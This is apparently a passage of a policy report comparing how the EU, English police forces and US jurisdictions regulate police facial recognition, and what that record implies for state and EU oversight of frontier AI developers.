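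Existing systems may have longer to comply. The Act as adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems meet its requirements, unless they changed the design significantly before then. Many police databases are old enough to qualify for this later deadline.

Lawmakers kept the ban on live facial recognition. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they also added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026.

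The postponement did affect live use in one respect. Article 5 requires police to assess the effect on fundamental rights "as provided for in Article 27", but Article 27 was postponed. The better reading is that police must still do the assessment, because Article 5 makes it a condition of using the cameras, but the requirements in Article 27 for what it must contain do not yet apply.

Until 2027, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 is the main EU restraint on retrospective searches. It allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary and under a legal basis with safeguards. Each country wrote its own law to carry out the directive, so the details differ.

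### Where countries stand on live use

| Position | Country | Live use | Retrospective use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police use an exception | Germany | Hesse started in Frankfurt in 2025, under state law | Police search a national collection of photographs |
| Police use live recognition | Italy | In operation by October 2026 | Police search a national database |
| Government wants to opt in | Sweden | The government proposed a law in 2025 | Police search their own records |
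| No opt-in when the ban began | Netherlands | No national law allowed it | Police search photographs of suspects and convicted people |
| No opt-in when the ban began | Hungary | No law used the Act's exceptions | Since April 2025, for any petty offence |
| Explicit national limit | France | No facial recognition in algorithmic CCTV until the end of 2030 | Police search their criminal-records database |
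| Ban does not bind | Denmark | National law decides | The government announced in 2024 that police could use it in serious cases |
| Ban binds only in part | Ireland | National law mostly decides | A draft bill of 2023 would allow it for serious offences |

McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, reported the Italian deployment on 1 October. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency is monitoring the growing activity across Europe. Italians had argued about facial recognition and the AI Act that summer, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). In 2021 Italy's data protection authority refused to approve an earlier live system, SARI Real Time, because no law gave police a sufficient basis for scanning everyone in view.

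France is strict about live facial recognition but permissive about later searches. Its algorithmic CCTV analyses video for events such as crowd surges, but is not allowed to recognise faces. *Facial Recognition CCTV Ban* (2026), published by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that a new law extends this limit to 31 December 2030. The limit prevents police from identifying protesters instantly, but they can still compare an image from the same footage with their criminal records the next day. This is consistent with the reports of their search for rioters in October 2026.

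The clearest sign that the ban changed practice comes from the Czech Republic, where police had run live facial recognition at Prague airport since 2018 and switched it off in August 2025, after the ban took effect. No Czech law opted into the exceptions, so police could not use them even to search for a terrorist.

### Hesse and the third level

In Germany, the 16 states write the law on preventing danger, while the federal parliament writes the code of criminal procedure, which governs investigations. The AI Act's exceptions cover both areas. A state can let its police use facial recognition to look for a missing child or prevent an attack, but using it to find a murder suspect for prosecution requires a federal law.

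Hesse's parliament changed the state's police law in December 2024, and in July 2025 police began using live facial recognition in the district around Frankfurt's main station. With a judge's order, they can look for missing people, victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and people who pose a terrorist threat. These purposes closely follow the Act's wording.

The split between state and federal law leads to odd results. Police can use cameras near the station to look for a kidnapped woman, but state law alone cannot authorise a search for her kidnapper if they only want to arrest and charge him. If he still holds her, a judge might allow the search because finding him would also prevent harm. Police in Mainz, less than an hour away by train, work under another state's law.

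Other German police have used tools close to the boundary of the ban. Since 2018, Mannheim, in Baden-Württemberg, has tested software that detects movements such as punches but identifies no one, so the ban doesn't cover it. Saxony's police had a system that photographed people in passing cars and compared them with images of suspects within seconds, a delay so short that it would now almost certainly count as real-time. In 2024 it emerged that Berlin's police had borrowed the system for investigations. San Francisco's police had similarly used Daly City's equipment, but they did so to avoid a local ban, which Berlin did not have.

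Retrospective searches can cover large numbers of people without live cameras. After the riots at the G20 summit in Hamburg in 2017, the city's police collected a large volume of video and photographs, made templates of the faces in it and searched them for suspects. Most of the people in the footage had done nothing wrong. The city's data protection commissioner ordered the police to delete the templates in 2018, but a court overturned the order the following year. Article 26(10) would probably allow such a search, because the police were investigating specific crimes.

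### Hungary's ban on Pride

Hungary's police have used facial recognition in criminal investigations since 2015, and since 2024 for petty offences punishable by confinement. *Act III of 2025* (Nemzeti Jogszabálytár, 2025, in English), passed in March, extended its use to every petty offence from 15 April. It also banned assemblies that break a 2021 prohibition on showing homosexuality or gender change to minors, and made it an offence to attend one after police had announced the ban on the spot. The government's aim was to stop Budapest Pride. Participants risked a fine of up to €500, and organisers up to a year in prison.

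*Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2025) describes the Hungarian procedure. Police open a petty-offence case and send an image of a face, which may come from their own footage of the demonstration, to a system run by the Ministry of Energy. The software compares the image with a national register and returns the five closest matches, from which police may pick a suspect. They do not need a judge's permission. Covering one's face at a demonstration is a crime.

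A system that always returns five faces will sometimes return only lookalikes, so its error rate matters. The authorities would not tell the civil liberties union which software they used or how accurate it was, and police said they collected no figures on wrongful identifications.

A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the legality of this under the AI Act would depend on whether police used the software in real time or after the event. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, thought Article 5 forbade it, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. The three Hungarian groups argue that the system works almost in real time because police can open cases on the spot against any number of people.

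If Hungary's use of facial recognition at a march counted as real-time identification, no exception to the AI Act's ban would cover it, because attending the march is not a listed serious crime and carries only a fine. But if police filmed the march and searched the footage that evening, the ban would not apply. Article 26(10) would probably have forbidden that search, since the march had no link to a crime as Hungarian law defines one, but the article was not yet in force. Hungary could therefore have identified everyone at the march without breaching any part of the AI Act that applied at the time. The Law Enforcement Directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still gave grounds for a challenge.

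Leading members of the European Parliament condemned Hungary's law the day after it passed (eucrim, *Hungary*). *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), describes an open letter in which more than 40 organisations urged the Commission to investigate. In September 2025 ECNL and two other groups called for infringement proceedings, the Commission's procedure for taking a member state to court (ECNL, *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, 2025). A letter published by the Dutch state's publication service, Officiële bekendmakingen, suggested asking the EU Court of Justice for interim measures. A year after the law passed, ECNL reported that nobody had challenged Hungary's use of facial recognition.

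Budapest Pride went ahead as a municipal event in June 2025 and drew several hundred thousand people. Police announced they would not bring petty-offence cases against participants. Observers saw facial recognition vans there and at Pécs Pride that October, but this does not prove that police identified marchers. However, police investigated the organiser in Pécs, and Budapest's mayor faced charges in January 2026 over the Budapest event, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

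The law lost its purpose through a different case, in which the Court of Justice held in April 2026 that the 2021 prohibition itself broke EU law (HVG, *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől*, 2026). Prime Minister Viktor Orbán lost the election the same month, after 16 years in power. Pride took place without restrictions in June 2026, and on 13 October the new parliament voted 139 to 51 to rewrite the 2021 provisions (Bayer, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*, 2026). The authorities had also dropped proceedings against the 2025 organisers (Robson, *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*, 2026).

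Hungarian police may still have the facial recognition power. The ban on assemblies refers to the 2021 provisions, so it prohibits little now that parliament has rewritten them. The facial recognition clauses do not refer to those provisions, and they cover every petty offence. The clauses were still in force in mid-June, when Hungarian rights groups asked the new government to restore the earlier limits and then consult the public on which offences justify the technology. Robson's account of the October vote does not mention restoring those limits. If the clauses remain, police can still use facial recognition on demonstrators who commit a traffic offence by marching beyond the agreed route.

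### Who enforces the rules

National regulators enforce most of the AI Act. For police biometrics, each country must give the task to its data protection authority or to a body with equivalent independence. A company that breaks the Article 5 ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides how far its regulator may fine public authorities, so a police force may face no fine. The Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice, but it cannot fine a police force. The court ruled on Hungary's 2021 law almost five years after the Hungarian parliament passed it.

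Data protection authorities have a longer record of enforcement, and the cases over Clearview AI show which targets they can reach.

| Country | Year | Target | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2021 | Police | Fine of 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000 |
| Finland | 2021 | Police | Reprimand |
| Italy | 2022 | Clearview | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | Clearview | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | Clearview | €20 million, then €5.2 million |
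| Netherlands | 2024 | Clearview | €30.5 million |

Clearview's fines total €95.7 million, but the company has no office in the EU and denies that EU law applies to it. France imposed its second penalty because Clearview had not shown that it had complied with the original decision. Sweden's fine on its police was about a hundredth of the Dutch fine on Clearview, but it probably did more to change police behaviour, because a police force cannot ignore its own country's regulator as easily as an American company can. Swedish officers had searched Clearview without authorisation, and the regulator ordered the police to train staff, try to have the data they had sent deleted and, where secrecy rules allowed, inform the people concerned.

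The AI Act now also prohibits building face databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV, which is how Clearview built its collection. This gives regulators another ground for acting against the supplier but does not make fines easier to collect. The most useful precedent for acting against a police force that searches such a database is still the Swedish case, which relied on data protection law.

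### What the common floor evens out

The comparison of English forces included a hypothetical 15-year-old boy suspected of shoplifting. Police bound by the EU ban cannot use live cameras to look for him, whether they work in Frankfurt, Paris or Prague, because the ban's exceptions do not cover theft. In England, whether police can do so depends on the force.

Whether police can use the cameras to look for the missing girl still depends on where she is. Frankfurt's police could ask a judge for permission to use them near the station, while police in a country that has not opted in could not use them. But here a national parliament, rather than a chief constable, either decided whether to opt in or declined to act.

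National rules can differ more on retrospective searches. A French detective can search criminal records for a shoplifter's face, and Hungarian police could use the software even for a petty offence, but the Irish draft bill would allow such a search only for a serious offence. Article 26(10) will not remove these differences in 2027, because it permits searches for any crime and lets countries set stricter rules.

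The EU put its strictest rule on live scanning, which fewer countries had adopted, and its weakest on retrospective searches, which police already ran every day. This is the weak point in the design, because most police searches happen after the event. Live cameras scan thousands of people who have attracted no suspicion, which is a reasonable argument for treating the two differently, but a retrospective search of a whole demonstration also scans everyone in the footage.

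### Whether the exceptions legitimise live scanning

Civil-liberties groups wanted a complete ban, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live use. National governments insisted on exceptions. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic account of the negotiations, credits groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important part in protecting fundamental rights in the final text, which contains more prohibitions than the Commission first proposed.

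The groups object that an exception shows governments what they may lawfully build. Hesse's list of purposes, which follows the Act closely, supports this, as does the Swedish proposal. A police force that buys cameras to find one missing child has equipment that can search for anyone, and it will want to use that equipment often enough to justify the expense.

Defenders of the Act usually argue that police were already using live facial recognition before it, with less control. The ban ended Prague airport's system after seven years of use. The Act also gives police no new powers, since each country must pass its own law to allow live use, and a judge or independent authority must approve each search. In England, which has no such ban, live use has spread quickly.

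The ban limits what police may do now, but it may not limit them in the same way later. Hesse's parliament cannot add shoplifters to its list while the ban stands. But the EU can change the ban, and it can legislate quickly. The Digital Omnibus went from a Commission proposal in November 2025 to law in July 2026. Governments that have bought live systems before the next amendment will have more reason to ask the EU to allow their use for more crimes.

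## Whether jurisdictions learned from one another

If European governments ask to loosen the ban on live facial recognition, the best evidence for or against doing so should come from places that already use it more freely, such as England. That evidence will exist only if those places meet the five conditions for learning: variation, measurement, publication, comparison and revision.

### Two settings among seven forces

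American rules on the same search range from no limit to a warrant requirement to a ban. English forces vary less than their number suggests, with only two settings to compare. In 2025, PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition* reported that at least seven forces were using live cameras, and that most of them ran software tested by the National Physical Laboratory at a threshold of 0.64. Suffolk and Essex both used a different algorithm at 0.55.

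Suffolk's rule on lowering the threshold also closely follows Essex's. An officer may go below the usual setting with a justification, and Suffolk's example is the search for suspects after a terrorist attack.

Both forces said that their setting followed testing by the University of Cambridge. If Suffolk did choose its setting because of a test in another force's area, that would be policy learning. But Essex had used 55 since August 2024, six months before the Cambridge team tested its cameras with actors, so the test could only have confirmed the number. A force that relied on the test would also have had to discount its findings on missed matches and racial gaps. Suffolk had used the cameras only twice by then and had almost no results of its own.

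American cities copied one another too. Berkeley's council considered San Francisco's ban within months, before either city could have known how a ban affected investigations. Local bans spread quickly from 2019 to 2021 and then almost stopped. The effect of imitation may have faded, as it did early in Shipan and Volden's study of antismoking laws, but the rise in murders that turned New Orleans against its ban could also explain the slowdown. It would be hard to separate the two explanations statistically because only about two dozen places adopted limits.

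### How many wrongful arrests

Police forces count arrests, but it is mostly outsiders who count the wrongful ones. In 2024, the figure for known American cases was seven. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gave at least nine as of March 2026, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gave 15 on 10 June 2026.

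Yu and Wessler name 14 people in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, made the earliest arrest, of Nijeer Parks, in February 2019, and police in Orlando, Florida, made the latest, of Beau Burgess, in August 2025. Robert Williams of Detroit is often called the first because his case was the first to become public.

At least two more cases belong on a full list. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr. in Texas has sued the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica over his arrest. The ACLU's count covers ten states, but not Kentucky or Texas. Adding both men brings the total to 17.

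No one can turn the count of 17 into an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police run or how many arrests follow them. The count also lags by years. Police in Oklahoma detained Kimberlee Williams in June 2021 on warrants from Maryland, a state she had never visited, and she spent six months in jail. Her case became public only in 2026, so arrests from 2025 may still be coming to light in 2030.

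Some police agencies now have to report more about their use of facial recognition. Under Maryland's model policy, the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), each agency must also include the age, race and gender of matched people in its yearly figures, where records allow. Detroit's police must report weekly to a civilian board on the number of searches, the crimes involved, and how many searches produced a lead.

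These figures still can't be compared directly. Detroit's leads are matches that two examiners and a supervisor have approved, while Maryland's total counts matches that an investigator followed up. A department with careful examiners could therefore report fewer leads than one that follows up every name, even if both used the same software on the same photographs. Neither place has to report how many of the people identified were innocent.

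### Results that stay out of sight

Before the consultation on a new law opened in December 2025, a Home Office source told PoliticsHome that the government kept no record of forces' threshold settings, because forces already publish them on their websites. The planned regulator could start such a record.

A published threshold is of little use without the results it produced. The clearest example is Essex, which stopped its cameras in August 2025, though the public learned of this only in March 2026. Suffolk used the same software at the same threshold. Essex may have told other forces privately, but until then councillors, researchers and residents in Suffolk had no reason to ask whether their own force should pause.

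American police sometimes hide the use of facial recognition even from judges. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraudster to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in Montgomery County that facial recognition software had produced the name, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the Montgomery case. Yu and Wessler say police then concealed their reliance on the software when they applied for a warrant. In this case, a wrong name crossed county and state lines without the details that might have raised doubts about it.

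### Who does the comparing

Most comparisons come from people outside government. Journalists compared six English forces' treatment of children, and the ACLU compiles the list of wrongful arrests. The National Physical Laboratory is an exception. It tests different companies' software on the same faces, but it doesn't compare rules about watchlists, locations or arrests.

Legislators in New Jersey are still seeking basic facts about police facial recognition. Two bills would require the attorney general to study how police across the state use facial recognition and artificial intelligence, and the first would also require an assessment of how accurate available face-matching software is, according to Janoski. A committee heard the bills in October 2026, more than seven years after New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks.

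The Policing Project used meetings with police, lawmakers, academics and privacy groups to develop a checklist for legislation, covering testing, training, disclosure to defendants and remedies. The Royal Examiner reported that Katie Kinsey, the project's chief of staff, expects states to keep influencing one another. A checklist can help good wording spread between states, but legislators cannot learn from it which provisions prevent the most mistakes.

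### Detroit changes its rules

Detroit's police made three of the 14 arrests on Yu and Wessler's list: Michael Oliver in July 2019, Robert Williams in January 2020 and Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the department said its officers had only general policies to guide them when they arrested Williams, and that it later wrote a specific policy with three sign-offs. But the ACLU of Maryland cites a Detroit facial recognition directive that took effect in September 2019, four months before that arrest, and described a match as only an investigative lead.

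The directive did not protect Woodruff. She was eight months pregnant when officers arrested her for a carjacking, although nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. The department then changed its policies on line-ups and facial recognition, according to MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. The settlement of Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 made those changes hard to undo. The city paid him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported, and accepted a detailed set of rules. The text is in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

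- Officers may search only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion.
- The report on a match must describe flaws in the image and state how many other photographs of the same person the database holds. If the software passed over several of them, the match deserves less trust.
- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect. The line-up may not include the photograph that the search returned, and only a person who saw the offender may view it.
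- Officers may not make an arrest, or ask for a warrant, on a match and a line-up alone.
- Prosecutors must receive the report on the match in every case that leads to charges.

Robert Williams was arrested for shop theft on the basis of a facial recognition match and a line-up. Any one of the first, third and fourth rules could have prevented the arrest.

The department must also train its officers. It may not weaken these protections before June 2028, and a federal court can enforce the agreement until then. The limits also cover other agencies that use Detroit's system. Those agencies must sign an agreement and may request searches only for the purposes Detroit allows itself. Detroit's limits are one working example of a rule that applies to the agency running the search.

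Detroit has had no publicly known wrongful arrest from facial recognition since the settlement, but this is weak evidence that the new rules work. Police made three known wrongful arrests between February 2017, when their log of searches begins, and June 2024. At that rate, there would have been about one more since then. If the new rules had no effect, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing none, and a higher chance if cases take years to become public.

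The settlement's audit could provide better evidence. The department had to review every arrest or warrant that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023 and record whether independent evidence supported it. The settlement requires the department to notify prosecutors of unsupported cases but not to publish the results.

### Where Detroit's rules went

James White, Detroit's police chief, predicted that the policy would become a "national best practice and model for other agencies", according to Metro Times. Maryland was an early test. In August 2024 the ACLU of Maryland asked the state police to include Detroit's two main rules, on line-ups and on arrests, in the model policy that a new state law required. The ACLU supplied the wording and attached the settlement. Maryland's policy came out in October with neither rule, according to Government Technology's *Safeguards Absent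 in Maryland Facial Recognition Policy*. It repeats the law's requirement for independently obtained evidence but does not specify whether a line-up counts.

Maryland's agencies may adopt stricter rules than the model policy. Montgomery County, like Detroit, forbids officers to put the photograph returned by a facial recognition search in a line-up. The county may have taken the idea from Detroit or arrived at it independently. Its police had obtained one of the warrants for Kimberlee Williams.

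Indiana came closer. The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) forbids police to hold a line-up after a face match unless other evidence supports the belief that the suspect committed the crime. The governor signed the bill on 1 May 2025, ten months after the Detroit settlement, and it took effect that July (BillTrack50's *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025)). Adding Indiana to Laperruque's end-of-2024 count of 15 states with limits on police facial recognition makes 16.

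Indiana's bill was a general reform of line-ups, with rules on the number of people in them and on how closely they must resemble the witness's description. Its history gives little sign that Detroit influenced Indiana, although the timing suggests it did. The Indiana Courts Legislative Update's *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025) lists public defenders, innocence groups, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and an exonerated man among the supporters at a committee hearing. Its summary of the bill mentions neither Detroit nor facial recognition. Legislators may have learned from Detroit or from decades of research on mistaken witnesses, or they may have accepted a clause that campaigners proposed.

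Indiana's rule is also narrower because, unlike Detroit's rule on arrests, it does not cover an arrest made without a line-up. By Yu and Wessler's count, tainted line-ups contributed to at least seven of the 14 wrongful arrests. In other cases, including Kimberlee Williams's, an officer only compared two photographs and thought they looked alike.

US state laws on police facial recognition have become stronger overall. In 2019, by Laperruque's count, five states had limits, all of which covered only its use with body cameras. By the end of 2024, 15 states had limits. Thirteen of them went further than the 2019 laws, and seven of those had several stronger limits.

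Legislators who strengthened state limits on facial recognition had no results from the weaker limits to learn from. A ban on facial recognition in body cameras, for example, produces no data on searches of photographs. The strengthening may reflect campaigners asking for more each year, or publicity about wrongful arrests, rather than states learning that weak limits fail. New Jersey's rule came from a court. Laperruque wants the seven states that only forbid arrests based on a match alone to adopt Detroit's approach. Maryland, one of the seven, declined to do so.

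### The warning that kept failing

The best public evidence about any single rule concerns the lead-only warning, which tells officers that a match is a lead, not an identification. The ACLU of Maryland found that in most of the wrongful arrests known by August 2024, police had received this warning and made the arrest anyway. According to Right on Crime, Orlando's policy contained the warning when officers arrested Beau Burgess a year later. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's policy also contained it.

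The wrongful arrests show that the warning is not enough, but it may still help. If almost every department has the warning, almost every wrongful arrest will happen in a department that has it, even if the warning prevents many others.

Even so, 11 of the 14 arrests on Yu and Wessler's list took place after April 2021, when Robert Williams sued Detroit. By then it was public knowledge that such arrests happen when the software finds a lookalike, a witness or detective agrees, and nobody checks where the suspect was. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man they wanted. If departments had learned from Detroit's mistakes, one of their first changes would have been to check a suspect's height or home state.

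Courts may force the change instead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The ruling does not bind judges elsewhere, but it gives detectives and their employers a financial reason to check matches. A committee in New Jersey has also advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

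### What actually changed the rules

| Change | What prompted it | Evidence from another jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| English forces write criteria for watchlists, from 2020 | A court ruling against South Wales Police | A legal ruling, not results |
| Virginia replaces its pause with conditions, 2022 | A pause that legislators had planned to revisit | Federal software tests |
| New Orleans drops its ban, 2022 | A rise in murders | None known |
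| Detroit restricts line-ups and arrests, 2023–24 | Three wrongful arrests and a lawsuit | None known |
| The Met narrows its watchlists, 2024 | A wrongful stop, a review and a lawsuit | None known |
| Suffolk adopts a threshold of 0.55 | Its choice of the same software as Essex | Possibly the Cambridge test in Essex |
| Indiana restricts line-ups, 2025 | A campaign to reform eyewitness evidence | Possibly Detroit's settlement |
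| Essex pauses and alters its system, 2025–26 | Its own tests and false alerts | None known |
| Fargo stops using other agencies' searches, 2026 | Its own part in a wrongful arrest | None known |

Detroit, Essex and Fargo each learned from their own failures, which does little to justify separate rules. The laboratory argument is that separate rules let jurisdictions learn from one another, and the table has two possible examples of this, Suffolk and Indiana. Virginia used outside evidence, but it came from a federal testing programme.

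Some learning may go unrecorded. Officers talk at conferences, and a force may read its neighbour's results and decide to change nothing. Lobbyists can also pass on evidence. The ACLU's letter gave the Maryland state police Detroit's wording and an explanation of six wrongful arrests, but they still left the rules out.

### Croydon and Essex

Jurisdictions can learn what works only if someone finds out, and the Metropolitan Police says it has. The 173 arrests in Croydon came from 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and that offences involving violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

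The arrests are a real benefit. One woman had been wanted for more than 20 years, according to Q Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*, so ordinary policing probably would not have found her that winter.

The fall in crime is much harder to attribute to the cameras. The Met compared Croydon with the year before, not with similar town centres that had no cameras. If crime in those places fell by 8%, the cameras could account for only 2.5 points of Croydon's drop. The Met also chose Croydon because it had a lot of crime, and places chosen when crime is at a peak tend to improve whatever the police do. Offenders may also have moved a few streets away. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) reported more carefully that the trial "coincided" with the fall.

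The cameras also ran for only about 101 hours, or just over 2% of the six months, based on 173 arrests at a rate of one every 35 minutes. They could still have reduced crime if the people arrested had been committing many offences, or if others stayed away because they did not know when the cameras were on. But the effect would have to be strong to show up across the remaining 98% of the time.

The Met reported a 12% fall in crime after three months, according to HSToday's *12% Crime Reduction Following New Live Facial Recognition Pilot in UK*. If crime was spread evenly over the period, the fall in the second three months was about 9%, so any effect did not grow as arrests accumulated.

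The home secretary did not wait for this evidence before announcing a fivefold increase in camera vans in January 2026. The trial had two months left to run, and the public could still respond to the consultation on a new law. Big Brother Watch complained of a pattern of forces keeping whatever they have tried. The Met later cited Croydon in support of cameras in the West End, and its announcement said that "the results speak for themselves" (Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*).

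A Cambridge study found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments in Essex, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), which opposes the technology. The group doesn't describe the study's design or comparison group, so the finding can't be compared directly with Croydon's. The cameras may have had no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect a modest fall in crime. Essex also used vans that moved between towns, while Croydon's cameras stayed in one place, so both results could be correct.

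Comparing American cities that use facial recognition with those that ban it does not reliably show whether it works, because cities do not adopt the technology at random. New Orleans allowed it when its murder rate was the highest in the country, so a later fall could be mistaken for an effect of the technology even if murders had peaked by chance. Cities with bans are also poor comparison groups when their detectives ask neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

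Racial gaps in arrests are equally hard to interpret. If the Black share of arrests rises after a department buys the software, the cause may be matching errors, a database of photographs from past arrests, the neighbourhoods where police use the software, or another policy introduced that year. Comparing cities with and without the technology also cannot show whether requiring a warrant works better than limiting its use to a list of serious crimes.

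### A planned comparison across forces

In January 2026 the Home Office promised 40 facial recognition vans, which it could not deliver all at once. It could have drawn lots to decide which 20 town centres got a van first, and used the other 20 as a comparison group until their vans arrived. It could still do this with any vans it has not yet delivered. Each force would count crime in the same way, both in the town centre and in the surrounding streets, so that researchers could see whether crime had moved.

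Suppose that crime in similar town centres changes from one year to the next with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The smallest effect that the trial could reliably detect, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, would be:

Detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × 10 × √(2 ÷ 20) ≈ 9 percentage points

So 40 vans would be just enough to detect a fall as large as Croydon's. On the same assumption, a single town centre would have a fall of 10.5% or more about one year in seven without any cameras.

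False alerts on the street are too rare to be a practical way of comparing rules, such as a stricter threshold or a shorter watchlist. At the Met's rate of one in 250,000 faces, a trial would need to scan about 12 million people under each rule, or about four years of the Met's scanning, to detect that one rule halved the rate. Replaying the same video through the software, as the National Physical Laboratory does, would be faster.

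Missed matches are much easier to study. If the system finds 51% of volunteers at one setting, about 470 passes by volunteers at each setting would be enough to detect an improvement to 60%. The test would need more passes if the same people walked past repeatedly. Several forces could test two settings on alternate days and pool the results, at the cost of some actors' wages.

Wrongful arrests after retrospective searches in the United States are also too rare to compare between states. A more common outcome, suggested by Detroit's audit, is the share of arrests made after a match that were supported by independent evidence. Reviewers could take 200 case files from each of Indiana, Maryland and a state with no rule, remove the place names, and score them all against the same definition of independent evidence.

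## What the police evidence implies for frontier AI oversight

Nobody could assemble 200 comparable case files on frontier AI. The French consultancy inno3 counts only about a dozen companies worldwide that have trained models large enough to face the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose AI. California's first official figures on incidents are due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Evidence on how well governments can share the oversight of these companies therefore has to come from other technologies, and the divided rules on police facial recognition have a record of about seven years.

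### Who regulates the developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how they test for and respond to catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

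Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework and sets its own danger thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking them. English police policies are similar, since a force writes the rules and a court can hold it to them. But the Court of Appeal rejected South Wales Police's policy as too vague, whereas SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover and sets no minimum for what the company must commit to. An early dispute concerned the wording of a company's own framework. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model that crossed the company's "high risk" cybersecurity threshold without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI disputed the allegation.

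New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Before doing any of these things, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services. They must also share the cost of running the scheme (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*) and report incidents within 72 hours. The legislature later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law, adopting the $500 million revenue test and cutting the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

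Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent audits, which large developers must undergo every year from 2028.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission enforces these rules itself across the EU, whereas national governments decide which exceptions to the Act's ban on live police facial recognition their forces may use.

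| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours after discovery | Without undue delay |
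| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual audit | The Commission can evaluate models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's maximum penalty equals 3% of the annual revenue of a company that makes about $33 million a year, and a company that small would not count as a large developer.

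The United Kingdom has relied mainly on cooperation to oversee frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies that build them. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill, and Britain had no specific statute for either frontier AI or police facial recognition.

### Federal attempts to override the states

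Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but its members have repeatedly tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025 congressional leaders considered a 10-year ban on enforcing those laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 that July. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 36 state attorneys general protested by letter against a similar proposal for the annual defence bill. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

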